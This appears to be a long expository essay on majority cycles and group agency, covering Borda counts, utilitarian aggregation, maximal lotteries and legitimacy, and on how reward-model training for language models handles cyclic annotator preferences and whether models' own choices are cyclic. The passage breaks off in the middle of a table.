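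List and Pettit argue, in part, that an agent who tries to act on inconsistent attitudes will break down. The committee in the discursive dilemma has grounds to give its landlord notice and grounds to stay, but it can't do both. Townsend quotes Pettit's view that standards of rationality are just standards that agents generally do better by meeting. Pettit also stresses dealings with outsiders, and *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014) says that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments, as people can. A landlord, for example, can't rely on a tenant who might hold both that it will renew the lease and that it won't.

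These are good reasons for an agent to be consistent, and an agent with too many inconsistencies would be impossible to interpret. But they don't show that a single cycle is too many. If we know Mr. S.'s preferences, we can predict what he will do whenever he has to choose between two posts. Our predictions fail only when he can choose among all three. We can often predict what a committee will choose even when its majority preferences form a cycle, because its rules determine how it reaches a decision.

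Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that groups can be agents but denies that they are fully rational. A person can tell us what she intends, either directly or through a spokesman. But a group can speak only through its members, so Flanagan thinks we can discover its intentions only by applying some rule, such as majority voting, to the members' attitudes. No rule short of dictatorship guarantees that the resulting intentions will fit the group's beliefs. So either we stop speaking of what courts and legislatures intend, or we accept that their intentions are sometimes not rational.

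Flanagan's example is *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1949. Five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. sue citizens of the states in federal court. But three of the five relied on one argument and two on another, and a majority of the nine rejected each argument. Lawyers still treat the result as the Court's decision.

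List and Pettit suggest that a group in this position could vote again on which of its judgements to revise. Flanagan answers that this is just one more rule, that courts don't use it, and that the extra vote could itself produce a cycle. The office committee, for instance, could give up p, give up "if p then q", or accept q. If its members ranked these three repairs in the same pattern as they ranked offices A, B and C, every repair would lose to another.

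List and Pettit's better reply to Flanagan's starting point is that we can often tell what a group intends from what it does. If a company closes all its shops in France and sells its warehouses there, we can conclude that it means to leave the country, even if we don't know how its board votes.

Flanagan tolerates intentions that don't fit a group's beliefs, but thinks a majority cycle should stop us from saying that the group intends anything, because a circular intention is hard even to imagine. Flanagan adds that counting votes on a decision will reveal a cycle, but won't reveal that a court's reasons are inconsistent. Votes don't always reveal a cycle, though, and those on the Powell amendment couldn't have. It still seems right to say that the House of Representatives decided to reject the school bill, whether or not its majority preferences were cyclic. A group's procedure can give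 it a definite intention even when its majority preferences are cyclic.

### What follows from a majority cycle?

Someone who learns that a group has a majority cycle might draw any of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| There is no group agent | The group has no preferences except the majority's, and nothing with cyclic preferences is an agent |
| There is a group agent, but it is irrational | The group is an agent, the cyclic preferences are its own, and such preferences are irrational |
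| The group has a reason to change its procedure | The cycle causes problems that the members care about, and another procedure would be better overall |

The committee's cyclic preferences are a weak reason to deny that it is an agent, because Mr. S. also has cyclic preferences and he is an agent. Buchanan would also deny that the committee is an agent, but not because of the cycle, since he would say the same about a committee whose majority preferences formed a perfect ranking.

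Calling the group irrational requires an argument that cycles are irrational, such as Gustafsson's money pump, and a reason to attribute the cyclic preferences to the group itself. The members' votes aren't enough to show that the group has these preferences. On List and Pettit's account, a group can accept q while most of its members reject it, so it can also prefer A to C while most of them prefer C to A. The charge of irrationality is most plausible when a group acts on every majority vote and has no way of correcting the results. The office committee does this when it deals with the broker, so if it is an agent, it is open to the same criticism as Mr. S.

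The members can have a reason to change their procedure even if the committee is not an agent and cyclic preferences are rational. They only need to dislike paying extra rent, or letting whoever sets the agenda decide the result. This is close to Arrow's defence of collective rationality. Since the reason is practical, its strength depends on how likely cycles are and how serious the drawbacks of the alternatives are. Pettigrew's point that a person may never meet a money pumper is therefore relevant, even if Gustafsson is right that it doesn't bear on whether someone is rational.

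The benefits of cycles also matter. In a parliament that can repeal this year's law next year, the hope of winning later may be worth more to minorities than a consistent ranking. But an outvoted member of a committee that signs a ten-year lease has no such hope, because she can't reopen the question until the lease runs out.

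## How can a group reach a settled choice despite a cycle?

A committee about to sign a ten-year lease has to settle on one office, even if its majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow's theorem means that every method of choosing has some drawback, but the drawbacks differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most social choice theorists now study these trade-offs and no longer see the theorem as simply bad news. The office committee can try several methods on its four options, A, A-minus, B and C.

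### Giving points for rank

The Chevalier de Borda, who disagreed with Condorcet about how to count votes, proposed giving each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. With four options, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none.

| Office | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
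| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A-minus | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Totals can't form a cycle, so the committee now has a ranking, with A at the top. The broker can't get his extra rent either, since A always scores more than A-minus.

But A wins only because A-minus, which nobody would choose, is on the list. If the members rank just A, B and C, each office gets 3 points. Adding A-minus gives A an extra point from every member. C gains a point only from members 1 and 2, and B only from member 1, because the other members rank those offices below A-minus.

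A chair who draws up the list can exploit this. If he wants B, he leaves out A-minus and adds B-minus, which is B at a slightly higher rent. B then gets 6 points, A gets 5 and C gets 4. He doesn't need to control the order of voting, because there is only one vote. The others can respond by adding inferior copies of their own favourites, and if all three copies are on the list, A, B and C tie again. They can also rank the offices insincerely. Member 2 prefers A to B, so she could put A first and B last, which would give A 6 points and B only 5.

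Under Borda's method, adding an option can even make one that beats all the others lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models, gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. Then someone suggests green. The three rank the colours blue, red, green, and the two rank them red, green, blue. Red now wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue and everyone prefers red to green. Borda's method escapes Arrow's theorem by violating independence, which is why adding green can change the winner from blue to red.

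### Adding up how much people care

Borda's points treat every step in a ranking as equally important. Member 1 might like C almost as much as B and find A dreadful, and a group could take that into account by adding up its members' utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group has to do something like this. The conditions are:

- Each member ranks gambles by expected utility.
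- The group does the same.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, perhaps with a constant added. By the last condition, the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on the members' utilities for it. The group's utility and the members' utilities are all averages over the gamble's possible results, and only a weighted sum gives the same group utility whether we combine the members' utilities before or after averaging. If the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever some members do and none prefers the other, we can make all the weights positive.

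The theorem doesn't show that a group should have transitive preferences, because the second condition already assumes it. It does show what such a group has to look like. Here is one set of utilities that fits the committee's rankings, with 100 for each member's best office and 0 for the worst:

| Office | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 52 | 100 | 162 |
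| C | 60 | 100 | 0 | 160 |
| A-minus | 0 | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |

With equal weights, A wins. If member 2's numbers count for 10 per cent more, C wins, and if member 1's count three times as much, B wins. We can't work out the right weights from the members' choices, because tripling all of member 1's numbers would leave her preferences between offices, and between gambles on them, unchanged. To choose the weights, we have to compare how strongly each member feels.

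More detailed information about each person separately isn't enough. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites a 1977 result by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler showing that, with at least four options, Arrow's impossibility returns even if the group knows everyone's preferences over gambles.

Putting every member on the same scale from worst to best, as in the table, is called *relative utilitarianism*. It treats the members alike, but a version of the trick that works on Borda's method works here too. Without A-minus, A becomes member 1's worst office and drops to 0 on her scale, while C drops to about 56. C then wins by about 156 to 152, so including A-minus again changes the winner. The committee could prevent this by fixing the ends of everyone's scale in advance, but the members would have to agree on where to fix them. They would also have to answer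 honestly. Member 2 could get C, her favourite, by claiming that A is worth 49 to her instead of 52.

### Drawing lots

The committee could also choose at random. To decide what chance each office should have, we can start from the *majority margin* of one option over another, which is the number of members who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. This table gives the margin of each row over each column:

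| | A | A-minus | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| A-minus | −3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

We can compare two lotteries by the average margin between an option drawn from one and an option drawn from the other. If lottery p gives option x the chance p(x), lottery q gives option y the chance q(y), and M(x, y) is the margin of x over y, then p's average margin over q is the sum of p(x)q(y)M(x, y) over all pairs x and y. A *maximal lottery* is one whose average margin over every lottery is at least zero.

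For the committee, it gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. This lottery's average margin is (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 against A, and it is also 0 against B and C. Its average margin against A-minus is (3 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1. So the lottery never loses on average, and it beats any lottery that gives A-minus some chance.

No other lottery over A, B and C does as well. To avoid losing to A, a lottery must give C at least as much chance as B. To avoid losing to B, it must give A at least as much as C, and to avoid losing to C, it must give B at least as much as A. All three chances must therefore be equal.

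The mathematician Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984. At least one always exists, which follows from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The committee's three offices are like rock, paper and scissors, where the safest strategy is to play each a third of the time. If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery always selects it. Fishburn also showed that a Pareto-dominated option is never selected.

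The chances needn't be equal if some majorities are larger than others. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates compare budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each option a chance proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets two thirds and A and B get a sixth each. Since these are budgets, the delegates can combine the proposals in those proportions instead of drawing lots. Our committee might similarly spend a third of the ten years in each office, though it would have to move twice.

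### Utility without transitivity

Fishburn also developed a theory of utility that allows cycles. It assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of options, whereas ordinary utility theory assigns one to each option. The number is positive if the person prefers x to y, and reversing the pair reverses its sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). To compare two lotteries, we average these numbers over the possible pairs of results, just as we averaged the margins. If φ(x, y) is always u(x) − u(y) for some ordinary scale u, the theory reduces to expected utility theory. Otherwise the person's preferences can form a cycle, but there is always some lottery to which she prefers no other.

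If Mr. S.'s three preferences among his posts are equally strong in this sense, he doesn't prefer any other option to a lottery that gives him an equal chance of each post. That weakens the complaint that a cycle leaves him without a justified choice, at least when he can choose by lot. Brandl and Brandt also use this result against the money pump, since someone who could choose any lottery over the three options would pick this one and wouldn't be tempted to exchange it. But the department head doesn't have to offer Mr. S. a lottery, and once the draw has given him a post, he prefers another.

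For groups, Brandl and Brandt assume that a member prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better result when we draw once from each. Her φ is then 1 or −1 for any two options she doesn't rank equally. Adding up everyone's φ gives the majority margins, so a maximal lottery comes from a kind of utilitarianism that only requires counting how many members prefer one option to another. They prove that, for preferences like these, this utilitarianism is the only way of combining them that treats all members alike and satisfies Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions, suitably extended to lotteries. They avoid Arrow's impossibility result because they don't require the group's preferences to be transitive.

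The group's preferences between A, B and C are therefore still cyclic. The members' preferences can become cyclic too, even if they rank the options themselves consistently. This happened with the three decks of cards, where each deck usually beat the next.

### Guarding against extra options

Like Borda's method, a maximal lottery depends on the list of options, but a chair can't manipulate it by adding inferior copies. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, state this kind of protection as one of two conditions:

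- *Composition-consistency*: adding variants of one option doesn't change the chances of the others, and the variants divide their joint chance as they would if they were the only options.
- *Population-consistency*: if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they still choose it when they vote together.

Options count as variants if everyone ranks them next to each other, as the committee's members do with A and A-minus. Under composition-consistency, the two together get a one-third chance, the same as A would get without A-minus. Everyone prefers A to A-minus, so A gets all of that chance. Population-consistency protects a group against a planner who tries to change the result by dividing up the voters.

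Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both conditions, given some background assumptions, such as that a lone voter choosing between two options gets the one she prefers. Borda's method and picking a random member's favourite both satisfy population-consistency but not composition-consistency, although in our committee the random pick also happens to give A, B and C a one-third chance each.

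The original proof described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof to groups with a definite number of members and confirms that no rule without randomness can meet both conditions. But the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is fixed and finite, other rules can also meet both conditions.

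### Keeping to the draw

Suppose the committee draws A. Members 1 and 2 prefer C to A and have enough votes to overturn the result. If they do, the cycle resumes and the broker can start making offers again. The lottery settles the choice only if the members bind themselves to the draw, for example by authorising someone to sign the lease as soon as the result is known.

The members face a similar problem before the draw. Members 1 and 2 both prefer C to A, so they would vote to transfer some of A's chance to C, and the maximal lottery would lose a straight majority vote against the resulting lottery. It is not beaten when lotteries are compared by average margins, because member 3's loss counts for as much as the other two members' gains combined. Richard Zeckhauser noticed in 1969 that majority votes between lotteries can be intransitive, and Brandl and colleagues point out that using average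 margins removes this problem. But the members then have to accept in advance that lotteries will be compared by average margins and not by a vote on each one.

The group's members might accept a lottery, because it gives each an equal chance of their favourite office. Brandl and colleagues think people would accept a lottery more readily for a small group's regular choice of meeting place than for a presidential election. When a group draws lots often, good and bad luck tend to even out. A ten-year lease is a harder case, because anyone who dislikes risk might prefer a tolerable office to a one-in-three chance of the worst.

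### Moving only if nobody objects

Instead of drawing lots, the committee could keep its current option unless every member agrees to change it. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, uses committees of this kind to model financial markets and people with competing desires. Each member, or "subagent", vetoes any change that would lower her utility.

Under this rule, our committee would move from A-minus to A, but it would keep A, B or C if it already had one of them. The committee has gaps in its preferences between those three offices, where the majority's preferences formed a cycle. These gaps aren't ties, so a small discount on another office usually wouldn't persuade the committee to move.

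The broker can't move the committee from A to A-minus through any series of offers, because every member would end up with lower utility and no member ever accepts an offer that lowers their utility. Wentworth argues that a large enough committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options that have gaps but no cycles.

The drawback is that the committee's choice depends on where it started, and it can get stuck with one option when every member prefers another. Suppose it is renting A-minus and can get A only by moving to B first. All three members prefer A to A-minus, but they stay in A-minus because members 2 and 3 veto the move to B. They know that member 1, who likes B best, would then veto the move to A.

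Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, describe the same trap with two friends who share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. If they have mushroom, John refuses to swap it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David refuses to swap it for pepperoni. Wentworth had argued that a group with such gaps in its preferences was not wasting anything. He and Lorell now argue that the friends could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto. Likewise, members 2 and 3 could agree to move to B if member 1 promised to let the committee go on to A.

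The contract is more complicated if nobody knows which offers will come. If there are many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni but few to swap mushroom for anchovy, David could lose more than he gains. Wentworth and Lorell propose deciding by chance whether each friend gives up his veto. The friends set the probabilities so that they are as likely as before to end up with anchovy, but more likely to get pepperoni and less likely to get mushroom, which they both want. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with gaps like these has a reason to keep making contracts until it acts on a single ranking.

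This seems right about the trap, but it may not produce a full ranking. If the members know which offers are coming, they can make a deal about those offers and leave their other gaps alone. If they don't, they have to agree on how likely the offers are. Wentworth and Lorell admit that there may be no contract that suits everyone if beliefs differ, and that it is odd for their traders to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

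Our committee's members also disagree about how to fill the gaps between A, B and C, since each would like a different ranking. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a bargaining problem, and bargaining can break down. The veto at least ensures that nobody has to accept a contract that leaves her worse off than she expects to be without one.

### Giving reasons for the choice

The political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Penn ask when a group can justify its choice even though the cycle remains. In their theory, set out in *Principles and Legitimate Choice* (2014), a group starts with a *principle*, which is any accepted way of comparing options two at a time. The principle might be majority preference, and it may be cyclic. Patty and Penn don't ask whether it is a good one.

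Nou, in *The Possible Dream*, a review of the book in which the theory appears, explains what a legitimate decision requires. Each step towards it must fit the principle and follow from the earlier steps, and the group must be able to explain why it left out any other options. With majority preference as the principle, the committee can justify three of its offices:

| Final choice | The committee starts with | Why it moves | Why it leaves out the rest |
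|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A majority prefers A to B | A majority prefers B to C, and everyone prefers A to A-minus |
| B | C | A majority prefers B to C | Majorities prefer C to both A and A-minus |
| C | A | A majority prefers C to A | A majority prefers A to B, and everyone prefers A to A-minus |

Like Mr. S., it can't defend A-minus this way. It would have to start with B, the only office that loses to A-minus, and it couldn't explain why it left out A, which beats both. Patty and Penn hold that a group can always explain some choice, though not every choice.

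Unlike the premise-based procedure, this approach doesn't need one judgement to be a logical reason for another, so it suits a choice between offices. It also leaves more undecided. If the committee chooses A, members 1 and 2 can object that it could have justified C just as well. The explanation can show only that the committee followed its own standard, not that A is better than C, and the members still have to stick to the decision.

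For this reason, it matters that the group says how it actually decided. Patty and Penn (2014), in *A Social Choice Theory of Legitimacy*, argue that knowing a choice *could* be justified may not be enough, because people can reasonably ask how the group reached it. Nou thinks the theory works best for American government agencies, which must give reasons when they issue a rule and explain why they rejected the alternatives. A committee with the same duty would have to tell members 1 and 2, before signing the lease, that it rejected C because a majority preferred B.

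## What happens when an AI system is trained on the preferences of many people?

Companies that train language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, face a version of the committee's problem. They ask many people which answers are better, and those people disagree. The model still has to give some answer to each request, so the training method settles the disagreements one way or another.

### From comparisons to scores

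The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, has three steps:

1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people called annotators say which they prefer.
2. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

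The second step needs a rule that connects scores with comparisons. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the chance that someone prefers y to z is

P(y over z) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 0.69 predicts that two-thirds of people prefer y, and a lead of 2.2 predicts 90 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

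Now suppose the annotators are the committee of three, and A, B and C are answers instead of offices. Two-thirds prefer A to B and two-thirds prefer B to C, so A should score 0.69 more than B, and B should score 0.69 more than C. A then scores 1.39 more than C, which predicts that 80 per cent prefer A to C, but two-thirds prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that no scores can fit such a case. The leads of A over B, B over C and C over A would have to add up to 2.08, but they add up to zero whatever the scores are. The reward model fits best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

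### How likely is a cycle among annotators?

Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another wouldn't help. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the answer the majority prefers gets the higher score, however small the majority. They prove that, if no vote is tied, such scores exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. A cycle rules them out for the same reason that Mr. S. has no utility scale. Without cycles or ties, the majority preferences form a ranking, and numbering the answers from the bottom up gives the scores.

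Liu and colleagues also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. They assume that:

- there are at least three annotators
- each annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers
- the annotators' rankings are independent of each other
- either every ranking is equally likely, or rankings follow the *Luce model*

In the Luce model, every answer has a weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay between two fixed limits however many answers there are, the chance of a cycle with n answers is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

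We can see why by dividing the answers into separate groups of three. If there are three annotators and all rankings are equally likely, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. With 30 answers, the chance that at least one of the ten groups forms a cycle is about 44 per cent. With 300 answers it is over 99 per cent, even without counting cycles that mix answers from different groups. Unequal weights lower each group's chance, but the limits on the weights keep it above some fixed level.

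The result depends on adding answers. Adding annotators has much less effect, just as adding voters to an election does.

Some of these assumptions suit language models well. A model can write an enormous number of answers to almost any request, and only a few people will compare them, which makes this case more like the online polls than the national elections.

The limits on the weights are less realistic. If the best answer has nine times the weight of the worst, one annotator in ten will still prefer the worst. As the list grows, more answers have to fit between the same limits, so many are nearly tied. In reality, some answers are gibberish that nobody would choose, and annotators mostly agree when a question has a correct answer. Cycles seem more likely on matters of taste or opinion.

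A cycle may also be harmless, because a developer can ignore it if one answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that such a winner also becomes unlikely as the list of answers grows, though much more slowly. With three annotators, quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the chance of a winner.

These theorems concern the preferences people would have over everything a model might write. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few answers and that developers stop training before the model has fully adapted to the scores. They don't measure how often real annotators' preferences form cycles, so the theorems don't show how often developers encounter a cycle among the good answers.

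### Why standard training follows Borda

A reward model can get the majority's preference wrong even when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues restate a theorem by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often.

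This is because the best-fitting scores correctly predict each answer's total, even when the formula can't match every comparison. That total is the sum of the shares of people who prefer the answer to each of its rivals, which equals its Borda score divided by the number of people. An answer with a higher fitted score also has a higher predicted total, so the fitted scores and the Borda scores give the same ranking.

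In the earlier example of five people choosing between red, blue and green, red won with 7 Borda points to blue's 6, although three of the five preferred blue. The best-fitting scores make these predictions:

| Comparison | Actually prefer the first | Predicted to prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two percentages add up to 140 in both columns. Because the model matches that total but underestimates red's lead over green, it overestimates red's support against blue. It therefore wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue.

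Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population with these preferences and trained the model to name a favourite colour. Standard training made it answer "red" almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it answered "blue".

Standard training does follow the majority if only one person judges each comparison, according to a 2025 result by Jiancong Xiao and others that Dong and colleagues cite. Each pair then has only one judgment, so the reward model has no 60–40 splits to balance. But one person's answer is a poor guide to what most people prefer.

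In a three-way cycle like the committee's, the Borda scores tie. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model on such a cycle, small accidents of training gave green a slightly higher score. The model then named green every time, though most of the imaginary population preferred another colour to it. Anyone testing the finished model would find a clear and stable preference that came from the training method rather than from the people.

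### Training a model to hold its own against any rival

Developers can avoid this by doing without scores. They can train a model to predict what share of people prefer one answer to another, which can represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle. They then look for the language model that does best against its toughest rival:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here π and π′ are language models, which we can think of as lotteries over answers. P(π over π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Rémi Munos and colleagues call this approach *Nash learning from human feedback*, because its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model could do better by changing alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose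 at random.

In the tested version, the language model competes with itself by writing several answers, each of which earns a reward equal to the average share of people who prefer it to the others. If one answer becomes too common, the answers that beat it earn more. When trained on the cycle, the model named each colour about a third of the time. In the five-person example, it nearly always answered "blue", whether or not green was in the data. Both results match the theory, but in a very simple setting with imaginary people and one-word answers.

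Liu and colleagues value the method because it can preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties, the trained model varies its answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. If one answer does beat all the others, the model always gives it, even if 49 per cent of people prefer a different one. In the five-person example, the model never answers red, although two people like red best.

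The method can ignore a minority even when there is a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example of four answers with the same pattern of majorities as offices A, A-minus, B and C. The equilibrium gives three of the answers a one-third chance each and never picks the fourth, which corresponds to A-minus. Excluding A-minus was clearly right for the offices, because everyone preferred A to it. But in this example, a third of people prefer the excluded answer to the one that corresponds to A.

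### Keeping several criteria separate

Cycles often arise when people combine several criteria into one comparison, as Thoma did with her flats. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, therefore have a judge compare answers on each criterion separately. They look for a language model that does well on its worst criterion against a strong rival:

maximise over π the minimum over k and π′ of [Pₖ(π over π′) + β × D(π′)]

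For each request, k is the criterion on which π does worst. D(π′) measures how far the rival has moved from the original language model, and β sets the penalty for this. Without the penalty, every model could score badly under the formula. Suppose everyone finds answer X more accurate and answer Y clearer. A model that always gives X loses every clarity comparison to a rival that always gives Y. A model that gives each answer half the time wins only 25 per cent of clarity comparisons against that rival, counting a tie as half a win. With a single criterion, some model can always win at least 50 per cent of comparisons against any rival.

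The solution is a version of what earlier researchers called a *Blackwell winner*, after the statistician David Blackwell. It exists even if the preferences on every criterion are cyclic. With the penalty, the toughest rival also has an exact formula, so developers need to train only one model.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Another AI model acted as the judge, using a checklist written for each request, so any cycles came from that judge and not from a group of people. Judging the items on the checklist separately made cycles less common but did not eliminate them. The larger model got these results on two tests of general requests, which a different AI model marked:

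| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4 | 37.1 |
| Checklist combined into one score | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| One overall comparison against a strong rival | 44.2 | 55.3 |
| Separate criteria against a strong rival | 49.2 | 55.4 |

Keeping the criteria separate added five points on Arena-Hard but almost nothing on AlpacaEval. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the AlpacaEval results for answer length, the version with one overall comparison did slightly better.

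Developers could apply the method to disagreements between people by treating each group's preferences as a separate criterion. Training would then concentrate on whichever group the model served worst, whereas a maximal lottery can leave a large minority with nothing. The developers would still have to decide which groups to count.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep a score for each answer but add a second part that can represent cycles. In their model, the strength of the preference for y over z is

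s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + v(y)ᵀWv(z)

The first part, r(y) − r(z), is the usual difference in scores. In the second part, v(y) and v(z) are lists of numbers that describe the answers, and W is a table of numbers arranged so that swapping y and z reverses the sign of this part. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns s into a percentage.

In the simplest version, v gives each answer a position on a circle, and the second part is the sine of the angle between two positions. Suppose three answers have equal scores and are evenly spaced round the circle. Each is then 120 degrees ahead of the next, so s is 0.87, and the model predicts that 70 per cent of people prefer each answer to the next one round. If a fourth answer beats all three, the model can represent this by making its score more than one point higher than theirs, because a sine is never greater than one. An earlier model that used only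 positions couldn't do this on a circle, because the three answers are spread all the way round and no position is ahead of them all.

Huang and colleagues then train a language model towards a Nash equilibrium of these preferences. The first round uses only the scores, and later rounds gradually bring in the cyclic part. They compared the method with Bradley-Terry scores and with the earlier model that used only positions:

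| Test | Bradley-Terry | Positions only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (choosing the better answers) | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Arena-Hard (writing answers) | 40.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |

These results come from a reward model with 2 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2 was less than one point. The Arena-Hard result also reflects the gradual training schedule, which the other two methods didn't use.

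Better test results don't show that the annotators had cyclic preferences, since the extra numbers could help a reward model in other ways. The ranking and the cyclic part are also fully separate only if the positions average to zero. In one trained model the positions averaged (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may include some of the ranking. So we can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

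### Does a more detailed reward model help?

A reward model may not face a cycle if it can't tell some of the answers apart. Suppose it can't distinguish A from C in the committee's cycle. It has to give them the same score and predict an even split between them, although two-thirds of people prefer C. But the cycle disappears, because the model treats A and C as one answer. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B and one-third prefer C to B, so on average that answer ties with B.

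If the reward model can distinguish all three answers, it loses no information, but it must now fit the whole cycle. It does this best by giving all three the same score, so its predictions are the same as before and just as inaccurate.

Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error always divides into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same, and the *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit. A more detailed representation of the answers reduces the first part but can increase the second by revealing more cycles. The same is true of *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

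They tested this on artificial preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. As they made the representation more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that a more detailed representation can make a reward model worse.

A reward model that can distinguish more answers could always give the same scores as a less detailed one, so with unlimited data and perfectly fitted scores, more detail can't increase the total error. The low point in the middle presumably reflects how Dong and colleagues fitted the scores, or the limits their theory places on those scores. Real reward models are imperfectly fitted too, so the low point may still matter in practice.

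But extra detail can't remove the error that a cycle causes. Once a reward model can distinguish all the answers, any avoidable error that remains comes from preferences that no single score can represent. If those preferences form a cycle, developers have to either use a method that allows cycles or use scores that contradict at least one majority's preference.

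## Do AI systems have cyclic preferences of their own, and will more capable ones lose them?

People ask language models to choose between things, such as two essays or two flights. Researchers can check whether a model's choices are cyclic, as Tversky did with students. When they speak of a model's preferences, they usually mean only that it chooses as if it had them, which leaves open whether it really wants anything.

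### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model four sets of 50 items and made it choose between every pair in a set:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice
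- which of two American cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

A model's answer can depend on the wording of the question or on which item comes first. So Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, and calculated how often the model chose each item.

Some of the results are plain cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

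Researchers have usually treated such cycles as random errors around one ranking. This explanation can be tested. Suppose a model has a fixed score for every item, adds an independent random error to each score, and chooses the item with the higher total. Its choices must then satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if it chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it must choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

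A model can violate this condition without having a cycle, as three imaginary models show:

| X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Strong stochastic transitivity | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 85% | Satisfied | No |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | Violated by 20 points | No |
| 70% | 80% | 40% | Violated by 40 points | Yes |

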